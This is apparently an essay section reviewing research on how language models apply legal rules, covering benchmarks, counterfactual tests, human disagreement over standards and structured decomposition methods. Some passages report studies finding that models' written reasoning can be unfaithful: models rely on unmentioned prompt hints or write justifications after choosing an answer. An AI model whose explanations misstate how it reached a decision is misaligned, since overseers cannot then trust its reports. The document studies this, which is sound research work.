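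A cleaner way to count these cases is to ask questions whose intermediate steps have fixed answers. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on environmental law enforcement, does this for penalties. The model has to classify the industry, decide whether there was a violation, find the legal basis and state the penalty. A program compares each step with an answer key, and a response with the correct penalty still fails if any required step is wrong or missing. This removes the risk that a grader is too harsh, but it works only where experts can fix the steps in advance.

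### Why a faulty step can leave the answer unchanged

Many legal questions, like Sophia's and David's, have more than one route to the same outcome, so a correct conclusion can hide faulty reasoning. A simple calculation shows how often this can happen. Suppose a rule has four conditions, all of which must hold. A model states whether it thinks each condition holds, is right with probability *p* each time, and makes its mistakes independently. It answers yes if it thinks all four hold, and no otherwise.

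If all four conditions hold, a single mistake changes the answer to no, so every correct conclusion is reached without a mistake. The chance of a correct conclusion is p⁴, as with the multi-step problems in RuleArena, which is 81.5 per cent when p is 95 per cent.

Now suppose that exactly one condition fails. The correct answer is no, and the model reaches it unless it thinks that all four hold. For that, it has to misjudge the failing condition and judge the other three correctly:

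chance of a right conclusion = 1 − (1 − p)p³

When p is 95 per cent, the model reaches the right conclusion 95.7 per cent of the time. It judges all four conditions correctly only 81.5 per cent of the time, so in 14.3 per cent of cases it reaches the right conclusion despite misjudging at least one condition. These cases make up about 15 per cent of its right conclusions.

| Chance of judging each condition correctly | Right if all four hold | Right if exactly one fails | Share of those right "no" answers with an error |
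|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 92.7% | 29% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 95.7% | 15% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 3% |

The model is equally skilled in both situations, but it looks much better when the correct answer is "no". A benchmark where most correct answers are "no" will therefore overstate how well a model applies each condition.

Most of these errors are less serious than they sound. In about 95 per cent of the faulty "no" answers, the model correctly identifies the condition that fails but makes a mistake about another one. In the rest, it misses the real problem and reaches "no" by accident. Real explanations may also contain fewer errors than the calculation implies, because a careful writer can stop after finding one condition that fails. But mistakes are not really independent, because a model that has misunderstood a condition will misjudge it in case after case.

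#### Cues, memory and explanations after the fact

A model can also choose the right answer because of how the options are worded or ordered. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers reordered the options or suggested an answer in the prompt. This changed what models chose without a corresponding change in their stated reasoning. The cues led models to wrong answers in these experiments, but in an ordinary exam they could just as easily lead to the correct one.

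A model may also reach the right answer because the case was in its training data. Mishra and colleagues took their questions from a published book, so this could be true of some of them. The grader found answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3 that chose the right letter but gave text that didn't match the option. Mishra and colleagues think this could mean that those models were trained on very similar material. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the students found two such answers from Mistral as well.

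In both situations the model chooses an answer first, and any explanation it then writes is a justification for that choice. The explanation may be wrong even though the answer is right.

### Is the written explanation how the model decided?

All the counts so far rely on the assumption that the explanation shows how the model reached its answer. If it doesn't, a false sentence in the explanation may be weak evidence of how the model decides cases. For example, GPT-3.5 may have compared $34,000 with $75,000, answered "no", and added the remark about diversity only because answers to this kind of question usually include one.

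*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from prompt to answer. In faithful reasoning, the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, it reaches the answer directly, and the steps may look plausible without having contributed anything. A model can therefore decide reliably but explain badly, or guess and still write a flawless explanation, so counting errors in the text could overstate or understate how often it is right by luck.

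Researchers test for the shortcut by asking for the answer without any reasoning, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, or inserting a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written steps. *RFEval* (2026) includes a legal version of this test. It uses a language model to write an argument with a subtle flaw, such as overlooking a party's age or confusing hearsay with character evidence, and tests how the argument affects the model under study.

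Studies of whether models' written reasoning is faithful have had mixed results. According to the summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models often relied on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. In 2026, Boppana and colleagues found that models can keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. But Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure.

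If this pattern carries over to law, an explanation should be most informative in hard cases, such as a chain of exceptions that the model can't resolve without working through the steps. In an easy case like Sophia's, a false sentence in the explanation is weaker evidence that the model would get other cases wrong.

#### Swapping the legal authority

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested faithfulness on legal questions by keeping the facts of a case the same, changing the law that the model had to apply, and checking whether the verdict changed. In the paper's illustration, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. The model must decide in one prompt whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and in another whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.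 A model that applies the named article should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

The seven models, all open-weight, named the correct authority in 67 to 100 per cent of their answers. On human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions, their verdicts changed only 30 to 77 per cent of the time. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model's naming an authority is weak evidence that its verdict depends on that authority.

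The first figure is not very impressive, since the prompt told the models to name their authority. The second is harder to interpret because the same verdict can be correct under both laws, for example when the facts violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the correct verdicts differ. For contracts, they had 12 such cases per model, and the models changed their verdict in 50 to 67 per cent of them.

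Even that doesn't show that the models ignored the law. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time on each question, with independent mistakes, gives two different verdicts when it is right on both or wrong on both:

0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent

The models' overall accuracy on the contract task was 58 to 77 per cent, so ordinary mistakes could produce roughly the rates that Sadhu and colleagues observed. When they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" in another test, the models changed their answers in at most 22 per cent of cases. But the surrounding text still described the law, so a good lawyer wouldn't have needed the name either.

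The experiment shows that a correct citation doesn't prove that a model applied the cited rule. It can't be used to estimate how often models cite a rule without applying it, particularly the best closed models, which it didn't include.

### Changing one decisive fact

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing the facts and checking the model's answers. This works only if the correct answer to the changed case depends on the suspect step. Here are four versions of Sophia's case, with answers from an imaginary model that reverses the diversity condition but handles the amount correctly.

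| Parties | Claim | Correct answer | Model with the condition reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different states | $34,000 | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| Same state | $34,000 | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| Different states | $134,000 | Jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| Same state | $134,000 | No jurisdiction | Jurisdiction |

Raising the claim to $134,000 reveals the mistake, but moving both women to Nebraska while keeping the claim at $34,000 does not, because the amount still decides the case.

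The same change can distinguish a faulty rule from a faulty explanation. If GPT-3.5 had found jurisdiction over the larger claim, its remark about diversity would have been a faulty explanation that had no effect on its decisions. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with their own statements, describes a general version of this test. The tester changes the factors given as decisive in the model's written reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what that reasoning implied.

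*PROSE* (2026), which studies models' bias towards guilty verdicts, builds pairs of criminal cases in which one defendant is guilty and the other innocent. A model that always convicts would be right about the guilty defendant and wrong about the innocent one. The instructions for writing the innocent version allow only one element of the offence to change and forbid new people, new crimes and separate defences such as self-defence. If the defendant repeated the conduct, the change has to cover every act that could establish the charge. For example, if someone took three phones from a shop, a version in which the owner had agreed to give away one of them would still describe a theft.

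Wang and colleagues made similar pairs for contracts by rewriting a statement so that it no longer needed the missing assumption. In the example about information disclosed in any form, they replaced "verbally conveyed information" with "recorded information", which the clause explicitly covers. A model that accepts both statements may be adding the missing assumption.

The converse test changes something that should not affect the answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and found that adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy from 62.2 to 49.1 per cent, although the explanations remained coherent. At least some of the original correct answers therefore depended on there being no distraction, and a reader could not have identified them from the quality of the prose.

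A single pair is weak evidence, since a model that guesses yes or no at random will get both cases right a quarter of the time. A rule with four conditions needs at least five cases, one in which every condition holds and four that test whether the model notices when a different condition fails. The first is the most demanding, because a mistake about any condition changes the answer. A tester should also score the five as a set, because a model that always answers "no" would otherwise score 80 per cent.

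## What happens when the rule is vague and people disagree?

Testing a rule with five cases works only if people agree on which conditions hold in each case. Most of the legal tests so far, including nearly all of LegalBench, depend on this agreement. But AI principles contain many words like "harmful" and "respectful", and careful people can disagree about whether they apply to a particular response.

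Lawyers call a rule a standard when its key term needs this kind of judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) contrasts a speed limit of 45 miles an hour with a grocery store's duty to take reasonable care. A driver breaks the limit by going faster than 45, but whether the store was too slow to clean up a spill depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the aisle was.

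### How to score an answer when people disagree

Without an answer key, researchers can compare a model's answers with those of a group of people. One LegalBench task does this. Crowd workers read an insurance policy and a claim, then said whether the policy covered the claim. Guha and colleagues built the key from the workers' responses and allowed "unclear" as a third answer, but the key still reduces each group's opinions to a single label.

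Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, keep more of the disagreement. They take the probabilities that a model assigns to "covered" and "not covered" and compare the difference with the way people divided. If the two matched perfectly, then

share of people who answer "covered" = 0.5 + 0.5 × (P(covered) − P(not covered))

A difference of zero should correspond to an even split, and a difference of 1 to unanimity. In one case, a sculptor called Belinda fills her bath with paint to dip her sculptures in. The bath cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her home insurance covers "Escape of Water", which it defines as damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's difference was 0.85, which would match more than 92 per cent of people thinking Belinda was covered, but only 17 per cent thought so.

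Researchers can also measure how consistent a model's answers are. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked a model the same question 20 times. If one party wins 14 times and the other six, the model's stability on that question is 70 per cent. A harder version of the test rewords the question without changing its meaning.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose 80 per cent of people would call a response harmful. A model that always answers "harmful" is perfectly consistent and agrees with a randomly chosen person 80 per cent of the time. A model that answers "harmful" 80 per cent of the time, as people do, agrees with that person less often:

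0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent

The second model reproduces the disagreement exactly but looks worse on both accuracy and consistency.

A feedback model's label is a probability, so it can reflect disagreement. If 80 per cent of people would prefer response A, a label of 0.8 trains the preference model to match that split, while a label of 0.99 trains it as if almost everyone agreed. On a contested principle, the near-certain labels that Bai and colleagues got when their feedback model reasoned first would overstate how much people agree.

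### What people and chatbots call reasonable

The Duke University study by Patel and colleagues is the most complete comparison of people and models on a legal standard. They asked 500 people and 26 language models to give numbers for 25 situations in which the law uses, or might use, a standard of reasonableness. The questions included how many weeks a building project may overrun, how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take, and how many hours a 12-year-old may stay at home alone. Others concerned loans, pollution, data breaches, divorced parents and employment contracts. Thirteen of the situations came from an earlier survey by Kevin Tobia, who had found that the amount people consider reasonable falls between what they think is average and what they think is ideal.

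The researchers recruited the people through the survey site Prolific. They asked about half of them for the reasonable amount in each situation and the rest for the ideal amount, in case the models' answers leaned towards the ideal. They asked the models only for the reasonable amount. The models came from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI in 2024 or 2025, so none is among today's best. Each model answered every question 20 times, giving a number without any reasoning, much like the basic version of Bai and colleagues' feedback model.

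The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but statistical tests could usually tell the two groups apart.

| What the test compares | Questions with a clear difference |
|---|---|
| How widely the answers spread | 20 of 25 |
| The distribution as a whole | 23 of 25 |
| Whether one group tends to give higher numbers | 19 of 25 |

Many of these differences were moderate. For the last test, the researchers calculated the chance that a random model answer is higher than a random human one, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 means no tendency either way. The result was above 0.8 or below 0.2 on only four questions, about lawyers' fees, the detention of immigrants, a used car's mileage and a carmaker's spending on safety. None of the tests showed a clear difference on construction delays or inappropriate comments by a co-worker. The tests may make small differences look more certain than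 they are, because the roughly 500 model answers to each question came from only 26 models.

#### A standard treated as a rule

The models agreed with one another much more than people did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, they almost always answered 24 hours. At least half of their answers on the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50, while the typical human answer was $75 away from the human median. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a legal standard like a legal rule.

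Models sometimes varied more than people. The paper gives the typical distance from the median for 22 of the questions. People varied more on 13, the two groups tied on four, and models varied more on five. On one of those five, about the detention of immigrants, the typical distance was 60 days for models and 8 days for people.

For a developer, the agreement between different companies' models may matter more than the consistency of any one model. A panel of feedback models from several companies would not capture the range of human opinion on questions like the landlord's notice, because the models would all give the same answer. Models sometimes disagree about what an AI specification requires, but even when they agree, people may still be divided.

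#### Did the models favour governments and companies?

Patel and colleagues also found that the models tended to give answers more favourable to the government and to corporations.

| Question | Human median | Model median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
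| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a polluting company will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Length of a ban on working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The paper states that no model average was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to square with 10 and 90 days.

That gap could reflect a political leaning, or the models may have been recalling the law. US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and California presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. The instructions asked for *legally* reasonable amounts, so a model that had learned these figures could be expected to repeat them. Patel and colleagues think the training data is unlikely to contain the answers to such questions, but it probably contains these two.

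Some answers also went against the pattern. Compared with the models, people tended to let a city charge more for a demonstration permit and to tolerate more data breaches at a technology company. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't design the questions to detect such leanings, and they plan to add questions that do.

Their other worrying finding is that, across all 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a degree. The differences are small. The largest was between graduates and everyone else, with average similarity scores of 0.706 and 0.687 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The people themselves differed clearly by group on only three questions. Statistical significance means little here because the comparison used simulated samples, and enough of them would make almost any difference significant.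 All the model families showed the same pattern, though, so it deserves a larger study. In Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), Buccafusco describes the work as the start of a research agenda that will track AI behaviour over time.

Other evidence suggests that models have picked up more than the usual numbers. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel reran three human-subject experiments on language models, collecting more than 10,000 simulated judgements. Like the human subjects, the models gave more weight to what others normally do than to costs and benefits when they judged negligence. They also treated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, which is closer to the view of ordinary consumers than to that of elite lawyers. This should encourage developers who want "reasonable" to have its everyday meaning, though those who want a technical meaning would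 need to spell it out.

### Does rewording the question change the answer?

In 2024 a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked AI models for the ordinary meaning of the word and described their help in a separate opinion, although the word's meaning didn't decide the case. If a model's answer depends on how the judge phrases the question, it is much less useful as evidence of ordinary meaning.

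Purushothama and colleagues tested this on 138 insurance disputes, each judged by about 30 people in an earlier study. They asked 15 models about each dispute, wording the question nine ways. Some wordings differed only slightly, such as asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the claimant was covered, or that the claimant was *not* covered, and two offered the answers as options A and B.

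Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same judgement in all nine versions. The share of disputes that one 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged to be covered changed by 46 percentage points when "do you agree that John is covered?" became "do you agree that John is not covered?" On the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, whatever the facts were.

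But requiring nine identical answers is a severe test. One version asks whether the model *disagrees* that the claimant is *not* covered, which is confusing for people too. Nobody gave the nine versions to people, so there is no human score for comparison. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same answer to all nine versions in only five disputes, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 disputes. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, because the researchers wanted to test the claim that training on a vast amount of English is enough.

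GPT-4 also matched human opinion best. On the yes-or-no question, its probabilities explained 60 per cent of the variation in how people split. With the best possible cut-off, they predicted the majority's view in 83 per cent of disputes, whereas always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61 per cent.

Newer models have improved more in consistency than in agreement with people. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its answers still didn't track human judgements well. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, distinguishes whether a model answers consistently from whether its answers measure what people understand by the words. A developer who checks a feedback model only by rephrasing the principle would not learn whether the model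 applies it as people understand it.

Inconsistency is not always a fault. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert review pairs of answers in which the same model had decided for opposite parties, and the expert found no unsound legal analysis. All three of their models were unstable on one question, which depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", a standard on which lawyers could easily differ. If both answers are defensible, the variation between them is useful information, and a developer can keep it by averaging the model's answers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes an earlier method in which researchers took 20 samples from GPT-4 and combined the scores into one rating.

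#### Predicting a missing clause

The best results for models come from an experiment that does have an answer key. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a clause from real contracts, described a situation in which the clause would have mattered, and asked people and models to predict what the parties had agreed.

Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time, and models 88 per cent. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer, so rewording seems to matter less when a model has the whole contract. Arbel and Hoffman had argued for using language models to interpret contracts before they ran this test, but the parties to the contracts wrote the correct answers.

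The models were nearly perfect at filling in a missing contract term when the term was commercially normal, and about 60 per cent accurate when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one third from the particular contract's wording. If this carries over to AI principles, a feedback model will fill gaps well when the developer wants what most people would expect, and less well when the developer has deliberately chosen something else.

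### Models in the place of judges and jurors

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested which considerations influence a model when it decides a whole case. They gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run with 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment independently varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

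Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

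Posner reported a similar result in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In an experiment about which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave for two fictional crimes with those of 123 retired judges, and found significantly less disparity among the models' sentences.

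Irrelevant factors can still influence models' judgments. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked them to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Each case's evidence stayed the same, but the incriminating part came first in some runs and last in others. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.2's. Prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation didn't reliably remove the effect. A feedback model might likewise judge a response differently depending on whether a safety warning comes before or after the risky advice.

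Sympathy can still influence models in other ways. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models showed a smaller halo effect than people, so a good general impression affected their judgement less. But they showed a larger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see someone as more moral because she has been wronged. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors with varied backgrounds and were given emotional statements from defendants. The models' early impressions tended to persist, and ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. Posner and Saran's result may therefore depend on the role the model plays, since precedent gives an appeal judge a legal reason to ignore sympathy, while a juror's personal profile invites a response to it.

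### Is strict consistency a strength or a weakness?

The result in *Judge AI* could show either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

On the first view, GPT-4o did what a judge should do, because a defendant's likeability doesn't change what the precedent requires, and two defendants in the same legal position should get the same result. A developer has similar reasons to value consistency in a feedback model. For example, if the principle forbids stating a dose, the label shouldn't depend on how likeable the user is.

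Posner leans towards the other view. Experienced judges depart from the strict rule more than students do, and he asks whether anyone would want law students to be judges. If experience improves judgement, a model that decides like a student may lack, for example, a sense of when following precedent would be unjust. But this assumes that the judges departed from the rule out of wisdom. They could equally have done so because they liked or disliked the defendant, and the experiment doesn't show which.

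It also can't show whether a model understands what a standard requires, because ignoring a fact that the law treats as irrelevant is different from ignoring one that a standard makes relevant. The Duke study comes closer, because "reasonable" notice does depend on the circumstances, but its questions gave no circumstances. A model that answers "24 hours" to a bare question might answer differently if the question said that water was coming through the ceiling of the flat below. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts so that the terms supported the opposite conclusion, the models' predictions changed accordingly, which is some evidence that models respond to such details.

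A direct way to test a feedback model would be to change a circumstance that matters to the standard and check whether the model's labels change as people's judgements do. Suppose the model must choose the more respectful of two responses, one of which jokes about a man's age. In one version the user wants a toast for his sixtieth birthday, and in the other she wants a eulogy for him. If 70 per cent of people prefer the response with the joke in the toast and 10 per cent prefer it in the eulogy, the model's preference for it should fall by a similar amount. A model that treats "respectful" as a ban on jokes would rate that response equally low in both versions, and a test of consistency alone would not detect the error.

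## Do methods that enforce step-by-step application help?

Vague words like "respectful" cause some of the mistakes that models make with rules, but models also drop a condition, reverse an exception or stop at the first test that fails, even when every part of the rule is clear. An obvious remedy is to make them check the conditions one at a time. Methods for this range from asking for it in the prompt to letting the model answer only one small question at a time and leaving the final decision to an ordinary program.

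### Asking for the steps

Two early prompts used structures from legal training. In 2022 Fangyi Yu and colleagues added an instruction to follow the IRAC steps. In 2023 Cong Jiang and Xiaolei Yang explained the legal syllogism in their prompt and told the model to use it. In a legal syllogism, the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the outcome follows from the two. For example, nobody under 18 may buy alcohol, Tom is 16, so Tom may not buy alcohol.

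In *Chain of Logic*, Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024) compared both prompts with a plain one that gave only the rule, the facts and the question. They used eight LegalBench tasks based on three rules. The table shows conclusion accuracy, with their own method in the last column.

| Model | Plain prompt | IRAC prompt | Syllogism prompt | Chain of Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 92.3 |
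| GPT-3.5 | 76.3 | 57.2 | 75.5 | 87.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.2 | 65.3 | 58.4 | 74.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 63.1 |

Neither legal prompt made much difference to GPT-4, and both hurt the weaker models more than they helped. Most of GPT-3.5's 19-point loss with the IRAC prompt came from a single task, about whether a loan agreement stops the borrower from moving intellectual property out of the lenders' reach.

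The effects are equally small in newer models. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 264 questions from the Japanese bar exam, each given with the relevant articles of the law. The IRAC prompt changed the models' average accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.2 percentage points. The small effect is not very surprising, because the prompt includes an instruction to apply the rule but doesn't list the rule's conditions.

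More specific instructions don't reliably help either. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested different prompts on Chinese insider-trading cases. One prompt set out a path designed by legal experts, from the formation of the inside information to the penalty. Another asked the model to plan its own path and then follow it. The experts' path had mixed effects, while the models' own plans consistently improved scores. The scores measured how much of the experts' reasoning an answer covered and how coherent a model grader found it, so they don't show whether the conclusions also became more accurate.

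### Splitting a rule and putting it back together

Chain of Logic gives the model one worked example about a different rule, then has it deal with the new rule in the same six steps:

1. Label the rule, the facts and the issue (the prompt does this).
2. Split the rule into elements and give each a letter.
3. Write down how the letters combine.
4. Turn each element into a question and answer it, with a reason.
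5. Replace the letters with the answers.
6. Work out the result.

One of the three rules gives a state's courts power over a defendant if he is domiciled in the state (A), or if he has sufficient contacts with it (B) and the claim arises from those contacts (C). The model has to write this as *A or (B and C)*.

In one case, Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in California, Oregon and Washington. On his way to a job in Washington, he has a car crash in Oregon with Laura, who sues him there. With Chain of Logic, GPT-3.5 answered that A is false and that B and C are true, which makes the whole expression true, so the Oregon court has jurisdiction over him. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it had answered that the court does not have jurisdiction.

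Splitting up the rule changed GPT-3.5's answer by changing how it judged C, not by changing the logic. Both times, it found that Dustin had contacts with Oregon. The first time, it treated the crash as unrelated to his repair business. The second time, it treated the crash as arising from his contacts because it happened in Oregon. The method doesn't ensure that the new judgement is better.

Other errors did involve the logic. In one answer without the method, GPT-4 correctly found that the defendant lived in the state, which is enough on its own, but still reached the wrong conclusion.

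GPT-3.5 gained most from Chain of Logic on diversity jurisdiction problems that require adding up several claims, scoring 36 points higher on one set than with the plain prompt. GPT-4 had less room to improve, and its score on the loan agreements fell from 100 to 92.6 per cent.

Servantez and colleagues also removed one step at a time to see which mattered. Removing step 4 lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the personal jurisdiction rule by 49 points, although this also left step 5 with no answers to combine. Removing step 5 lowered it by about 5 points, and removing step 6 by about 4. These figures are rough, since most don't correspond to a whole number of the task's 50 cases. They suggest that asking about every element helped more than spelling out the logic.

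### Structured Rule Application

In Chain of Logic, the model still writes everything in a single response, so its answer about one element can influence the next, and it can ignore its own formula. Structured Rule Application prevents both problems. According to *When Condition Trees Help LLMs Apply Legal Rules*, which introduced the method, models often reach a conclusion before checking every condition separately. So an expert first turns the rule into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. Software then queries the model about each condition in a separate call and combines the answers with a fixed formula.

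An article of Japan's Civil Code from the bar-exam questions shows how such a tree could work. An adult ward is someone with a court-appointed guardian. A ward's contracts can be cancelled, except for purchases of daily necessities and other everyday transactions. Suppose a ward called Emi goes shopping without telling her guardian.

| Question, each in its own call | Emi buys rice | Emi buys a car |
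|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the buyer an adult ward? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Did she make the contract herself? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is it a purchase of daily necessities or another everyday transaction? | Yes | No |
| Formula: 1 **and** 2 **and not** 3 | Cannot cancel | Can cancel |

The model answers the three questions, and the formula determines from those answers whether Emi can cancel. Because the words "and not" are part of the formula, the model can't reverse the exception, as a model did with the forbearance agreement in RuleWeaver. It can still answer one of the questions wrongly.

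The researchers tested the method on 2,602 cases from 14 LegalBench tasks. GPT-4o's conclusion accuracy rose from 76.4 to 87.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5's from 66.4 to 88.6. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the smallest model, fell by half a point, perhaps because it often misjudged the conditions and a fixed formula can't correct those errors.

#### Why did the newer model start lower?

GPT-5.5's starting score in the paper looks too low. It got 66 per cent on the diversity jurisdiction tasks, ten points less than GPT-4o. On Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores higher than GPT-4o, with 86.5 per cent against about 80 and 82 for GPT-4o's two versions. The leaderboard covers a different mix of tasks, so a better comparison is with Servantez and colleagues, who used a plain prompt on LegalBench's six diversity tasks and got 73.9 per cent from GPT-3.5 and 87.1 from GPT-4. GPT-5.5 is unlikely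 to be worse than GPT-3.5 at comparing two people's states and adding up claims, so the set-up probably lowered its score.

The prompt format is one possible cause. Guha and colleagues put six worked examples in LegalBench's standard prompt for these tasks. In tests by Simpson and colleagues, such examples led GPT-5.4 to answer "yes" to nearly every contract clause in the task about promises not to sue. But in the same tests, GPT-5.4 scored between 85 and 96 per cent on three tasks with several conditions, also with worked examples, so the examples don't always cause trouble. GPT-5.5 may instead have had to answer without reasoning first, or the scoring program may have misread its replies.

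The cause affects how much of the gain can be attributed to the method. With Structured Rule Application, GPT-5.5 scored at least 91 per cent on every diversity task. That is about 25 points above its starting score of 66, but only about four points above the 87.1 that GPT-4 got with a plain prompt. The 11-point gain for GPT-4o is more believable, though its starting score on these tasks was also well below GPT-4's. Rerunning GPT-5.5 without examples and with its normal reasoning would settle much of this.

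#### When to avoid it

The paper also derives three criteria for when not to use the method, which together cover every case where it lowered a score. Its results suggest caution because a weak model may gain nothing from the extra calls, and a tree that a model builds for itself may not be good enough when the rule depends on precise distinctions between categories.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, say that a similar method requires a rule that settles the answer completely and breaks down into conditions a model can identify in the text. They tested what happens when the rule doesn't settle the answer by having models diagnose respiratory infections from patients' symptoms. Models that saw a few worked examples scored 97.9 out of 100, and the rule-based method scored 14.5. The rule-based method identified the symptoms correctly, but the same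 symptoms can fit several illnesses. A principle about which response is wiser would probably have the same problem, because no list of conditions settles which one is wiser.

### Translating the rule into code

Lawyers and programmers were turning statutes into code long before language models existed. In 1986, Marek Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act written in Prolog. In the modern approach, someone encodes the rule once, often with a language model's help. A language model then reads each new case and fills in the facts, and a logic engine works out the result.

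The engine always gives the same result for the same facts, and that result follows from the rule as encoded. It can't skip the veteran override in the spacecraft law, for instance, as several models did. Some engines can also check the rules before use for combinations of conditions that lead to contradictory results.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, encoded the definition of hearsay as five conditions and gave the model cases to analyze. In one case, an officer at the scene asked Martin whether he had punched James, and Martin smiled and nodded. The model found that the nod was a statement, that Martin made it outside court, that it asserted he had punched James, that a party was offering it on the question of whether he had, and that it served to prove he had. Because all five conditions held, the engine returned "hearsay".

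This method's effect depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's o1 rose from 78.7 to 93.6 per cent, but only in a version that also asked about the opposite of some conditions, such as whether the statement was made *in* court. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 79.8 to 66.0 per cent with the basic version. Its scores imply that it classified 31 of the 53 non-hearsay statements as hearsay. The engine applied the formula correctly, but the model had wrongly marked all the conditions as met.

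In their 2026 study, Sadowski and Chudziak tested 11 models on hearsay, descriptions of scientific methods and eligibility for clinical trials. They report F1 scores, which fall when a model misses true cases or accepts false ones. The average was 75.2 with worked examples and 79.8 with the engine. On hearsay alone, the engine's gain was 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance, and ordinary step-by-step prompting did about as well. Asking about opposites, which had helped o1 so much, lowered the average by five points.

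Simpson and colleagues report better results for the engine their company sells. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplying the facts, it got 94.8 per cent of 949 LegalBench cases right. It was right on 34 cases that Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong on its own, and wrong on 13 that Opus got right, a net gain of about two percentage points. On six tasks chosen at random, most of which involved classifying a single passage, its lead over either Claude model was not statistically significant.

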